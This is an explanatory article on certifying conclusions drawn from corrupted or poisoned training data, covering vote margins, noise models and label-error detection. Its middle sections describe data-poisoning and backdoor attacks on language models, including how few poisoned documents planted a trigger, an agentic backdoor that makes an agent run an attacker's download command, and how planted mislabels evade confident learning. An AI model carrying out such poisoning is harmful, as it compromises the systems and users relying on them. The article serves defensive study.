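# Certifying conclusions drawn from corrupted or conflicting training data

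## What does it mean to certify a conclusion drawn from unreliable data?

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. During training, a learning procedure might take a few thousand emails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam", and adjust a model until its outputs roughly agree with the labels. The trained model can then label an email that nobody has labelled yet, which is called prediction. Each item the procedure uses is a record, which can be a labelled example like these, a document, a row of a table, or a pair of answers with a note of which one a person preferred. The whole collection of records is the corpus. Some systems look records up when they receive a question instead of learning from them beforehand, but they depend on the records just as much.

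Certifying a conclusion means proving that it holds even if a stated amount of the corpus is wrong. The proof does not require finding the bad records, which matters because nobody can read and check millions of documents.

Some records are wrong by accident, as when an annotator marks an invoice as spam or a scanner turns a 7 into a 1. Others are in the corpus because somebody wanted the model to misbehave, a practice called poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who change only the labels, those who alter the inputs but leave the labels correct, and those who change both or make up whole records. Attackers often aim to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a pattern they have chosen. Where a system learns from its users, an attacker need only open a user account, as *Certified Defenses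 for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out.

Records can also contradict one another. If two documents give different years for the signing of the same treaty, at least one is wrong, but nothing in either shows which. A contradiction is visible, unlike a lone mistake or a well-made false record planted on purpose, but we can't tell from it alone what caused it. All of these problems, accidental or deliberate, are called corruption.

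### Why passing tests proves little

Suppose a team builds a filter that removes suspicious records, and it stops every published attack. The team has still learned much less about new attacks than about the ones it tested. Steinhardt and colleagues start from the observation that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so success against a known set cannot show that a new attack will fail. For example, an attacker who may alter ten records in a corpus of a million has about 3 × 10⁵³ ways of choosing which ten, before deciding what to write in them.

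Defences against corrupted training data also have a discouraging record. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers who adapt to a defence quickly break it. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that adaptive attackers were considered for only about 58 per cent of the defences. The newest of the five attacks that researchers test against most often dates from 2021. A defence that copes with hard attacks may still fail against easy ones. When Abad and colleagues re-ran a selection of defences, BadNets, a simple attack from 2017, still succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time against one of them. New attacks also keep appearing, and the one described in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one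 in which another model paraphrased every record.

A certificate limits the error that any attack could cause, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas an experiment measures only the attacks that were tried. Steinhardt and colleagues reported both for a classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, behind a filter that discards any record too far from the typical 1 or the typical 7. They added poisoned records amounting to 30 per cent of the clean corpus. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4 per cent, and their certificate put the upper limit for any attack at 7 per cent.

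The bound is approximate, though, and it assumes that the corpus is large enough for training error to resemble error on new cases, that the filter discards little that matters, and that the filter has an accurate model of a typical 1 and a typical 7. When the filter had to estimate these from the poisoned corpus, as any real filter would, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40 per cent. The 7 per cent bound still holds, but only for a filter the attacker cannot influence.

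### Threat model, budget and radius

A proof that covers every attack requires a definition of what counts as an attack. This definition, called the threat model, specifies who can corrupt records, which records they can corrupt, and how many. Some limit is necessary because no guarantee is possible for a procedure that learns from the corpus if an adversary can rewrite all of it. The maximum number or fraction of records that can be corrupted is the corruption budget, usually written *k*.

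Adversaries with the same budget can have quite different powers. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) distinguishes adversaries who may replace records, change only their labels, add records, remove them, or both add and remove. Which of these is realistic depends on the system. Steinhardt and colleagues let their attacker add records but not modify them, because systems constantly take in new reviews and user feedback, whereas changing a stored record first requires a break-in. They also assume that the attacker knows the clean corpus and the learning procedure, since relying on secrecy is poor security practice.

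The threat model also includes when the attacker can act. If a model's owners keep updating it from new feedback, an attacker can watch the model and adjust. According to *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), earlier certificates covered only attackers who choose their corruption in advance or plant backdoors.

Given a threat model, a certificate is a proof that a particular conclusion holds for every corruption within the budget. The certified radius is the largest budget for which the proof holds. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes its guarantee as a lower bound on how much an adversary must distort the corpus to change a given answer. Published figures can differ by one because some papers report the largest number of changes that provably cannot alter the conclusion, while others report the smallest number that might.

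The radius is only a lower bound. The true breaking point may be well above it, because the proof may overestimate what an attacker can do. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes its certificates as sound but potentially incomplete, meaning that any guarantee they give holds, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that an attack exists.

Certifying a conclusion does not require starting from a clean corpus, which nobody has. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress this about certificates that rest on votes in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. The proof starts from the corpus in hand, clean or not, and covers every corpus within *k* changes of it. If at most *k* records in hand are corrupt, the unknown clean corpus is one of those covered and would have given the same answer. However, the changes to check are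 the reverse of the attacker's, so someone who fears that an attacker has already inserted records has to check what happens when records are removed.

### A vote among seven records

Seven records bear on a question. Five give the answer X, two give Y, and the majority decides. How much corruption can the answer X survive?

The adversary does the most harm by changing a record from X to Y, inserting a record that gives Y, or deleting a record that gives X, depending on which of these it is allowed to do. The scores below compare votes for X with votes for Y.

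| Adversary's power | One record | Two records | Three records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter | 4–3 | 3–4 | 2–5 |
| Insert | 5–3 | 5–4 | 5–5 |
| Delete | 4–2 | 3–2 | 2–2 |

So one alteration cannot overturn X, but two can. X also remains the answer after two insertions, while a third can create a tie. For the same records and the same question, the certified radius is therefore 1 against an adversary who alters records and 2 against one who inserts them. A claim that an answer "tolerates two corrupted records" means little unless we know what kind of corruption is meant.

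The general rule for alterations follows quickly. Let V₁ be the votes for the leading answer and V₂ the votes for the runner-up. In the worst case each altered vote leaves the leader and goes to the runner-up, so it closes the gap by two. After *k* alterations the leader has V₁ − *k* votes and the runner-up V₂ + *k*. The leader is still ahead if V₁ − *k* > V₂ + *k*, which is to say if V₁ − V₂ > 2*k*. Votes are whole numbers, so the condition is

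V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1.

A majority survives *k* altered votes if it leads by at least 2*k* + 1. The lead in the example is 3, so the majority survives one altered vote; surviving two would require a lead of 5. An insertion or deletion closes the gap by only one, so a lead of *k* + 1 is enough to survive *k* of them.

Levine and Feizi measure corruption in a way that accounts for part of this difference. They count insertions and deletions, and treat an alteration as one of each, so it counts as two changes. By that measure the seven-record vote has a radius of 2, because X still wins after one alteration, two insertions, two deletions, or one insertion and one deletion. Changing the unit does not make the vote any safer.

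The vote also needs a rule for ties. If ties go to X, a third insertion no longer changes the result, so the radius against insertion rises to 3. The radius against alteration stays at 1, because seven votes split between two answers cannot tie.

Some systems do let records vote like this. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored records most similar to a new case and takes the majority of their labels. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) certifies such classifiers with the margin rule. But if the classifier always consults exactly the seven closest records, a planted record very close to the new case pushes out one of the seven. If the record it pushes out gave X, the insertion has the same effect as an alteration. Two insertions can now reverse a result that two insertions could not reverse before.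 The radius therefore depends on how the system uses its records as well as on the adversary.

The number of corrupted records is also a crude measure when corruption varies in degree. An attacker who may slightly change the brightness of a hundred photographs is different from one who may replace a single photograph with anything. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on the number of corrupted records, on how far their inputs and labels may move, and on how much the attacker may change the new case. They define a region, rather than a radius, that contains every combination of limits that an answer withstands. Their adversary may replace records but may not insert or delete them, so the region does not cover the second and third rows of the table.

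When the lead is too small, a system can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. The seven-record vote, for example, does not qualify if the operator insists on a budget of two alterations. Gao and colleagues build abstention into their voting rule, which returns no answer when no option has a strict majority. A system that abstains can still produce something useful. Ghitu and Wicker sketch an assistant that prepares a money transfer and flags the details with weak certificates so that a person can check them. The drawback of abstention is that a system can avoid all errors by always abstaining, which would make it useless.

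### Unchanged, harmless or true

So far, "survives" has meant that no corruption within the budget changes the answer. This property is stability. Most certificates guarantee it, and it is easy to mistake for a stronger guarantee.

An assistant trained on household-safety documents might be asked what can be mixed with bleach. If its answer is stable, an attacker within the budget cannot change a word of it. That may be more than anyone needs. Ghitu and Wicker observe, in a similar cleaning example, that a reply can begin with "To" instead of "You" without becoming more dangerous. The user needs validity, a guarantee that no corruption within the budget can produce a specified harmful answer, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, a combination that gives off toxic gas. A correctness guarantee is different because it concerns whether the advice is true.

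An assistant that answers "no" to every question is perfectly stable, because no change to any corpus can affect it. An attacker can never get it to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, but it also wrongly says that bleach can't be mixed with water, and it is wrong about every other question whose answer is "yes". Its radius is unlimited, but that is no evidence that its answers are true. In Gao and colleagues' definition, the claim about robustness must hold whether or not the prediction is correct.

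Validity can also hold against more alterations than stability does. The seven-record example shows this if we add a dangerous third answer, Z, which no record votes for. Two alterations can take the win away from X, but they leave Z with at most two votes and X with at least three. Z needs three alterations to win, which would give it three votes and leave X and Y with two each. The answer is therefore stable against one alteration and valid, with respect to Z, against two. In a two-answer vote this gap disappears, because the only way to change the answer is to produce the other one. The distinction matters much more in free text, where the number of possible answers is enormous.

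Counting votes cannot establish that a conclusion is correct without an assumption that connects the records to the world. Suppose that every uncorrupted record is true. Then X can be false only if all five records that give it are corrupt, so X is true whenever at most four of the seven are. This tolerance is much larger than the stability radius of 1, and the increase comes entirely from the assumption. If five honest sources copied the same error from the same textbook, the assumption fails, and X may be false even though nobody tampered with the records. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) gives guarantees of this conditional form, in which the answer is right unless the true rule lies outside an assumed class or the corruption exceeds a stated fraction.

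Researchers often report certified accuracy, which takes correctness into account but requires test cases whose right answers are already known. Jia and colleagues obtain a guaranteed minimum for it by counting the test cases on which the prediction is both correct and provably unchanged. Someone who asks the system a new question doesn't have the right answer, and the certificate guarantees only that the reply would not have changed. The accuracy on past cases is evidence about the new one only if the new one resembles them.

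## How little corrupted data is enough to change what a model says?

A certificate is useful only if its budget covers attacks that somebody could carry out. A proof that an answer survives ten corrupted documents gives little reassurance if a known attack succeeds with a few hundred. The size of each successful attack is therefore a minimum for a useful budget.

Most of the recent experiments study large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train a model on an enormous corpus, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Then, in post-training, they use smaller and more carefully chosen corpora to turn it into an assistant. They measure the size of a corpus in tokens (words or fragments of words) and the size of a model in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

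### The 250-document result

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models need larger corpora, so on this assumption they are harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

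They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

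The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score that is high when text is improbable, and they counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

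The number of poisoned records again mattered far more than their share when they changed the behaviour and the stage of training. They resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to make the same switch, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80 per cent, whether the fine-tuning corpus held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, however, adjusting the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example alters the model, changed the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

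Souly and colleagues do not claim that 250 documents would be enough for more complicated behaviour, or that their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Some of their results suggest the backdoors might not survive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In a rough simulation of post-training, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a similar treatment almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

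### Poison that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They studied whether poisoned pretraining text could affect an agent, a model whose output a computer executes, even after its developers had trained it further on only clean data. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker.

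They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same corpus of 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. Each model then went through three further stages without poison: imitation of good examples, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One version of the trigger was a rare string of characters placed in material the agent reads. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user's own request might well include.

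The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each test request. Their headline figure counts the attack as successful if at least one run contained the malicious command. They also reported the share of all runs that contained it. The two figures differ a great deal, as the results after all three clean stages show.

| Parameters | File path: at least 1 of 32 runs | File path: share of runs | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 runs | Rare string: share of runs |
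|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the first measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker with many targets, but a user who wants to know the risk of a single run needs the second. Comparing the two measures also shows that, in one of the 4-billion-parameter models, successes were concentrated in a minority of requests. In that model, 4 per cent of runs with the rare string contained the command. If every request had been equally vulnerable, about 73 per cent of requests would have produced at least one success in 32 runs, but only 20 per cent did.

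The clean stages did almost nothing to remove the stronger backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the headline figure was 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones and produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of runs on requests without the trigger. These figures are averages, and individual training runs varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, three runs that differed only in their random seed gave headline figures between 24.4 and 83.5 per cent. The kind of poisoned document mattered even more. In the largest model, the same quantity of a second kind gave a headline figure of only 3.2 per cent.

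Much smaller doses had much smaller effects. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the corpus, the rare string succeeded at least once on 1.4 per cent of requests to the largest model, and in 0.07 per cent of individual runs. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger that the researchers tried. These figures come from single training runs, so they are weak evidence about where the threshold lies, but they suggest that 250 is too few for this behaviour and this kind of document.

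It is not settled whether larger models are generally more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with model size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse after post-training. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When the comments made up 0.1 per cent of tokens, this rate rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After instruction training on clean data, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

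The two studies tested different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes. Graf and colleagues also used only 20 test sentences for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of two or three points could be noise. Neither trend necessarily holds for commercial models, which are far larger than any tested here.

### False medical claims

False statements in a training corpus can do harm without the trigger that a backdoor needs. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, with medical misinformation and trained models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. In a passage quoted by Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001 per cent) with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 articles, increased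 harmful content by 4.8 per cent. People judged the harm by reading hundreds of passages from poisoned and clean models, so an increase of this size corresponds to a fairly small number of harmful passages.

According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the poisoned models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change, even though the benchmarks included questions from medical licensing examinations. Such tests can miss the damage because choosing among given answers is a different task from writing a paragraph about vaccine safety, and because a test detects a falsehood the model has learned only if it includes a question about it.

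Alber and colleagues therefore proposed screening what a model writes. A language model first breaks the text into simple medical claims, each consisting of two terms and the relation between them. An algorithm then looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, here a database of 416,302 such relations among 21,706 medical concepts, and treats any claim it can't match as suspect. The screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that detection rate with the share of flagged passages that are harmful, was 85.7 per cent. These figures imply that about four in five flagged passages were harmful.

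The screen is a useful filter, but it let through about one harmful passage in twelve, so it is not a certificate. It also requires some trust in another corpus, because a program compiled the graph from published medical papers. If a true finding is too new to be in the graph, the screen treats it like a false one.

### The Pravda network

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which records were false because they had put them there. Establishing what caused a false answer from a commercial chatbot is much harder. The best-known dispute concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from the network. One interpretation is that the network had succeeded in corrupting the data behind the chatbots. Critics replied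 that a shortage of good sources explains the result. If hardly any reliable outlet has written about an obscure claim, the network's pages may be most of what a system can find on it.

Auditing the answers alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, so a false claim can come from a page published that morning even if the training corpus contains nothing like it. A better test would compare obscure claims with claims that reliable outlets have covered thoroughly. If the volume of planted pages causes the errors, the chatbots should repeat some of the well-covered false claims too. If the cause is a scarcity of reliable coverage, the errors should cluster where that coverage is thin.

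The problem could still do harm if the critics' explanation is right. If only one honest record bears on a question, two planted ones outnumber it, however large the rest of the corpus is. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the text. So a budget that looks large for a whole corpus may be far too small for a particular question.

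### A count or a fraction?

The estimated size of an attack on a larger corpus depends heavily on whether the attack needs a fixed number of corrupted articles or a fixed fraction of the training data. Alber and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, estimate that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would require 40,000 articles. They keep the fraction fixed, so a corpus 20 times as large needs 20 times as many articles. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 would still be enough.

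Souly and colleagues' results favour the count over the fraction, and Graf and colleagues' figures give some independent support. Graf's team trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a model with 709 million parameters and 0.001 per cent poison was trained on roughly as many poisoned tokens (284,000) as one with 65 million parameters and 0.01 per cent poison (260,000). The effects of the poison before post-training were close, at 11.1 and 9.5 percentage points, although the fractions differ by a factor of ten. The match is looser for some other pairs of models, and model size changes along with corpus size, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

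Hu and colleagues' results fit a constant count less well. In their single runs with 50,000 documents, the rare string succeeded at least once on 20.8 per cent of requests to a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8 per cent of those to a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Chance differences between runs may account for much of this gap. Even so, the near-constant count was found for particular attacks and may not hold for others.

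The poisoned documents also differed in length, averaging 1,680 tokens in the gibberish experiments and about 200 in the agent experiments. At those averages, 250 documents of the first kind contain 420,000 tokens, and 2,500 of the second contain about 500,000. A certificate that counts documents treats long and short ones alike, which is safe as long as its proof allows a corrupted document to contain anything.

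A count is the more natural budget for an outsider who plants pages on the web, because the attacker's effort does not grow when a developer collects more clean text. The budget should count only the records that reach the final corpus, which can be far fewer than the attacker published. Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant a web comment would survive collection and filtering. A fraction suits other threat models better. If one contractor in a hundred is dishonest, or annotators mislabel one record in a hundred, a corpus twice as large contains about twice as many bad records, so a fixed count becomes too low as the corpus grows.

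The two measures differ widely at the scale of pretraining. If the clean documents in the 260-billion-token corpus were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million of them. A certificate for 0.1 per cent of that corpus would have to cover 155,000 corrupted documents, about 600 times the 250 used in the gibberish attack. Even 250 is hard to certify. By the margin rule, a majority needs a lead of 501 votes to survive 250 alterations, and if the voters are separately trained models, that means training hundreds of them.

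## What changes if the errors are accidental rather than deliberate?

The margin rule assumes that every alteration lands where it does the most harm, but typing errors are as likely to hit records that don't affect the conclusion as records that decide it, and many cancel out. If all corruption were like this, a learner could tolerate far more of it, so any guarantee depends heavily on what we assume about the cause of the errors.

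### Four models of error

The mildest model is random label noise. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate it with a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers' luggage. The officer sometimes overlooks a stash, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent person's bag. Each label is wrong independently with the same probability η, and the travellers are still a fair sample.

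Real mistakes are usually spread less evenly across the wrong labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) point out in *Confident Learning* that in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". Class-dependent noise models this by giving each true class its own error rate for each wrong label, but which leopards are mislabelled is still random.

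Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, is much harsher. For each record, a biased coin decides whether an adversary may supply it. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let this adversary write anything, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true rule and the learner's internal state. Huber contamination, the usual model in robust statistics, is closely related. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, introduced an even harsher model, in which the adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which records to corrupt.

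Kearns and Li meant their malicious error model to cover accidents too. Their examples include a faulty teacher and failing hardware, which may fail rarely but corrupt data unpredictably when they do. They saw no good reason to assume that such errors would follow a regular pattern.

### How much of each can a learner tolerate?

Random label noise is tolerable at any rate below one half. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong on a fraction *d* of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

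*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η).

The true rule has *d* = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often. With 30 per cent noise, the true rule disagrees with 30 per cent of labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of cases disagrees with 34 per cent. Given enough records, the learner can find the true rule, or one very close to it, by choosing the rule that disagrees least. The number of records needed grows with the inverse square of 1 − 2η, so 45 per cent noise requires about 16 times as many as 30 per cent. At one half, all rules disagree equally often and the labels carry no information. Finding the best rule can also take impractically long, although Angluin and Laird give a fast method for one important family of rules.

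Under malicious noise, once the corruption rate reaches a fairly low limit, no number of records is enough. Kearns and Li prove that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the rate of corruption is below ε/(1 + ε). To illustrate a simplified version of their argument with the spam filter, suppose that one candidate rule treats invoices as spam, another does not, and the two agree about everything else. Invoices make up a tenth of genuine email, so 1,000 clean records include 100 of them. The adversary adds 100 more invoices, all with the wrong label. The corpus then holds 100 invoices marked "spam" and 100 marked "not spam" whichever rule is true, so a learner that picks either rule may be wrong on a tenth of all email. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the adversary supplies the same proportion of those too.

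The adversary wrote 100 of the 1,100 records, or one in eleven, which is ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 0.1. In a corpus of this size, random label noise at the same rate would have mislabelled about 10 of the 110 invoices, leaving about 100 correctly labelled, enough to settle the question.

A nasty adversary can do even more damage because it also removes true records. If 200 of the 1,100 records are invoices, it can relabel 100 of them to produce the same tie, which now covers 18 per cent of all cases. The table shows the general limits for two classes when the learner has unlimited records and always gives the same answer to the same case.

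| Error model | What decides which records are corrupt | What may be wrong | Lowest error the learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance, at one rate η | The label | Close to 0 if η < ½ |
| Class-dependent noise | Chance, at a rate for each true class | The label | Close to 0 if both rates are below ½ |
| Malicious noise | Chance, at rate η | Anything | η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty noise | The adversary, up to a share η | Anything | 2η |

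The limit for nasty noise stays at 2η even if the adversary may change only labels. Random noise and this restricted adversary make the same kind of change to the same number of records, so the difference in their limits comes entirely from the adversary choosing which records to change.

A learner that answers at random when the evidence is tied can lower its average error. On the disputed invoices, it would be right half the time. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomised rules can halve the limit for malicious noise and reduce the limit for nasty noise from 2η to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows how often each kind of case occurs. This helps when the long-run error rate matters, but not when a particular answer must be certified. A coin toss gives no reason to believe either answer, so abstaining would be more honest.

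Contradictions can also reveal a malicious adversary. If two records describe the same email but carry opposite labels, the adversary must have written at least one of them. A nasty adversary can avoid leaving this evidence by overwriting the true record instead of contradicting it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter for learners that have limited computing time and know how cases are distributed. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the rate of malicious noise they can tolerate may be any number of times higher than the rate of nasty noise. Methods that ignore contradictory pairs can tolerate at most about twice as much malicious noise as nasty noise.

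### The same 30,300 errors, with and without an aim

Suppose a corpus holds 101 records on each of 1,000 questions. Every question has two possible answers, the majority of its records decides, and 30 per cent of all records are wrong. A majority gives the wrong answer if at least 51 of its 101 records are wrong. If errors are independent, this happens with probability

∑ C(101, *i*) × 0.3^*i* × 0.7^(101 − *i*), summed from *i* = 51 to 101, ≈ 1.29 × 10⁻⁵,

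or about 1 in 77,000. The expected number of wrong answers across all 1,000 questions is 0.013.

An adversary can reverse the answers to 594 questions by placing 51 of the same 30,300 errors on each. Reversing a single answer takes only 51 errors, or 0.05 per cent of the corpus. A split of 51 to 50 might look suspicious, but the adversary can target fewer questions with 71 errors each, imitating the split of roughly 71 to 30 that accidental errors would produce.

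In malicious noise, chance picks the corrupt records and an adversary chooses their contents. If the adversary can change only the answers in those records, it gains nothing, because at worst it makes the same random 30 per cent wrong. It does more damage if it can also replace a record about one question with a record about another. A typical question keeps 71 true records, so 72 false ones outvote them, and 30,300 false records are enough to reverse about 420 questions.

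### Estimating who is reliable

If the errors are accidental, we can do better than counting votes by trusting some sources more than others. Measuring a source's reliability seems to require the true answers, which are what we are trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the reliability and the answers together. Their example was patient records, where several observers may report the same fact differently and nobody knows the correct answer.

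The calculation can begin by treating the majority's answers as provisionally true. It then compares each source's answers with the provisional ones to estimate how often the source gives each possible answer when a given answer is true. Next, it uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of every possible answer to every question. It repeats these two steps, which Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* describes in its documentation of one implementation, until the figures stop changing.

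A reliable source can outweigh several poor ones in this calculation. Suppose source A is right 95 per cent of the time, while B and C are each right 60 per cent of the time. A gives the answer X, and B and C give Y, so Y would win a majority vote. A's report favours X by 19 to 1. B and C each favour Y by 1.5 to 1, or 2.25 to 1 together. If X and Y were equally likely beforehand, X is now ahead by about 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

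Multiplying the odds is valid only if the sources make their mistakes independently, given the true answer. Honest sources can violate this condition too, since a blurred scan is likely to mislead everyone who reads it. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) therefore add each item's difficulty to the model, along with how easily its answer can be guessed. When there are two possible answers, "most sources are usually right" and "most sources are usually wrong" can fit the same records equally well, with every answer reversed. Ruling out the second possibility requires an outside assumption, and Han and colleagues show how to impose it or, where adversarial raters are a real concern, relax it.

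### Finding mislabelled records

Many corpora have only one label per record, so there are no disagreements between sources. Confident learning, a method from Northcutt and colleagues, instead compares each label with a model's predictions.

1. Divide the corpus into four parts, train a model on three, and use it to score the fourth. Repeat this until every record has a score from a model that did not train on it.
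2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" that the models give to records with that label.
3. Look for records that reach the threshold of a class other than their own. If an image has the label "fox" but its probability of "dog" reaches the threshold for dogs, count it as a probable dog. If it reaches several thresholds, take the class with the highest probability.
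4. Use these counts to estimate how often each class is mistaken for each other class, remove the suspect records, and train again, giving extra weight to the classes that lost many records.

Separate thresholds matter because a model may be more confident about some classes than others. In one of Northcutt and colleagues' examples, the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. A mislabelled dog is caught as long as its probability of "dog" is at least 0.8 and its probability of "fox" is below 0.6, so the predictions can be somewhat wrong without changing the result. They prove that the method finds exactly the mislabelled records if the noise is class-dependent, no record reaches the thresholds of more than one class, and the errors in the predictions stay within such limits. Members of each class must also be more likely to receive its label than members of any other class are. For example,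 a fox must be more likely than a dog to be labelled "fox".

Confident learning is useful in practice. Northcutt and colleagues used it to estimate that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet were labelled with the broader class "projectile". *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) combined it with human checks and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets.

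But deliberate mislabelling can defeat it. Suppose an attacker plants 400 images of dogs with a small yellow square in the corner and labels them all "fox". About 100 land in each of the four parts of the corpus. The model that scores any one part has trained on the other 300 or so, and may well have learned that a yellow square means "fox". If so, it gives the planted label a high probability, and the poisoned records make one another look correctly labelled. The proof doesn't apply here because the errors depend on the square, not just on the class. If the attacker alters the images but leaves their labels correct, there are no wrong labels to find.

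### Copying and collusion

Sources that copy from one another cause the same trouble for Dawid and Skene's method. *Data Fusion* (2015) gives an example with five sources, two of which copy a third. In a simple version with 100 two-answer questions, sources 1 and 2 are always right, source 3 is wrong on 20 questions, and sources 4 and 5 repeat all of source 3's answers. The majority is then wrong on those 20 questions. When the method measures the sources against the majority, sources 3, 4 and 5 appear perfect, and sources 1 and 2 appear to be wrong a fifth of the time. The next step gives the false answers a probability of 1, and the calculation stops there. A different starting point would not help, because the false solution fits the model better. It treats 40 individual answers as mistakes, whereas the true solution treats 60 as mistakes.

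Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava address this dependence between sources in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. The main clue to copying is shared false values, which, as *Data Fusion* explains, are much stronger evidence than shared true ones. Suppose two sources are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Independent sources would give the same wrong answer to about one question in 1,000, while a source and its copier would do so on one in ten. Each shared error is therefore 100 times as likely if there is copying. A shared true answer is only about 1.1 times as likely, because accurate sources usually agree anyway. The method uses this evidence to estimate the probability of copying for each pair of sources, and takes that into account when estimating which values are true.

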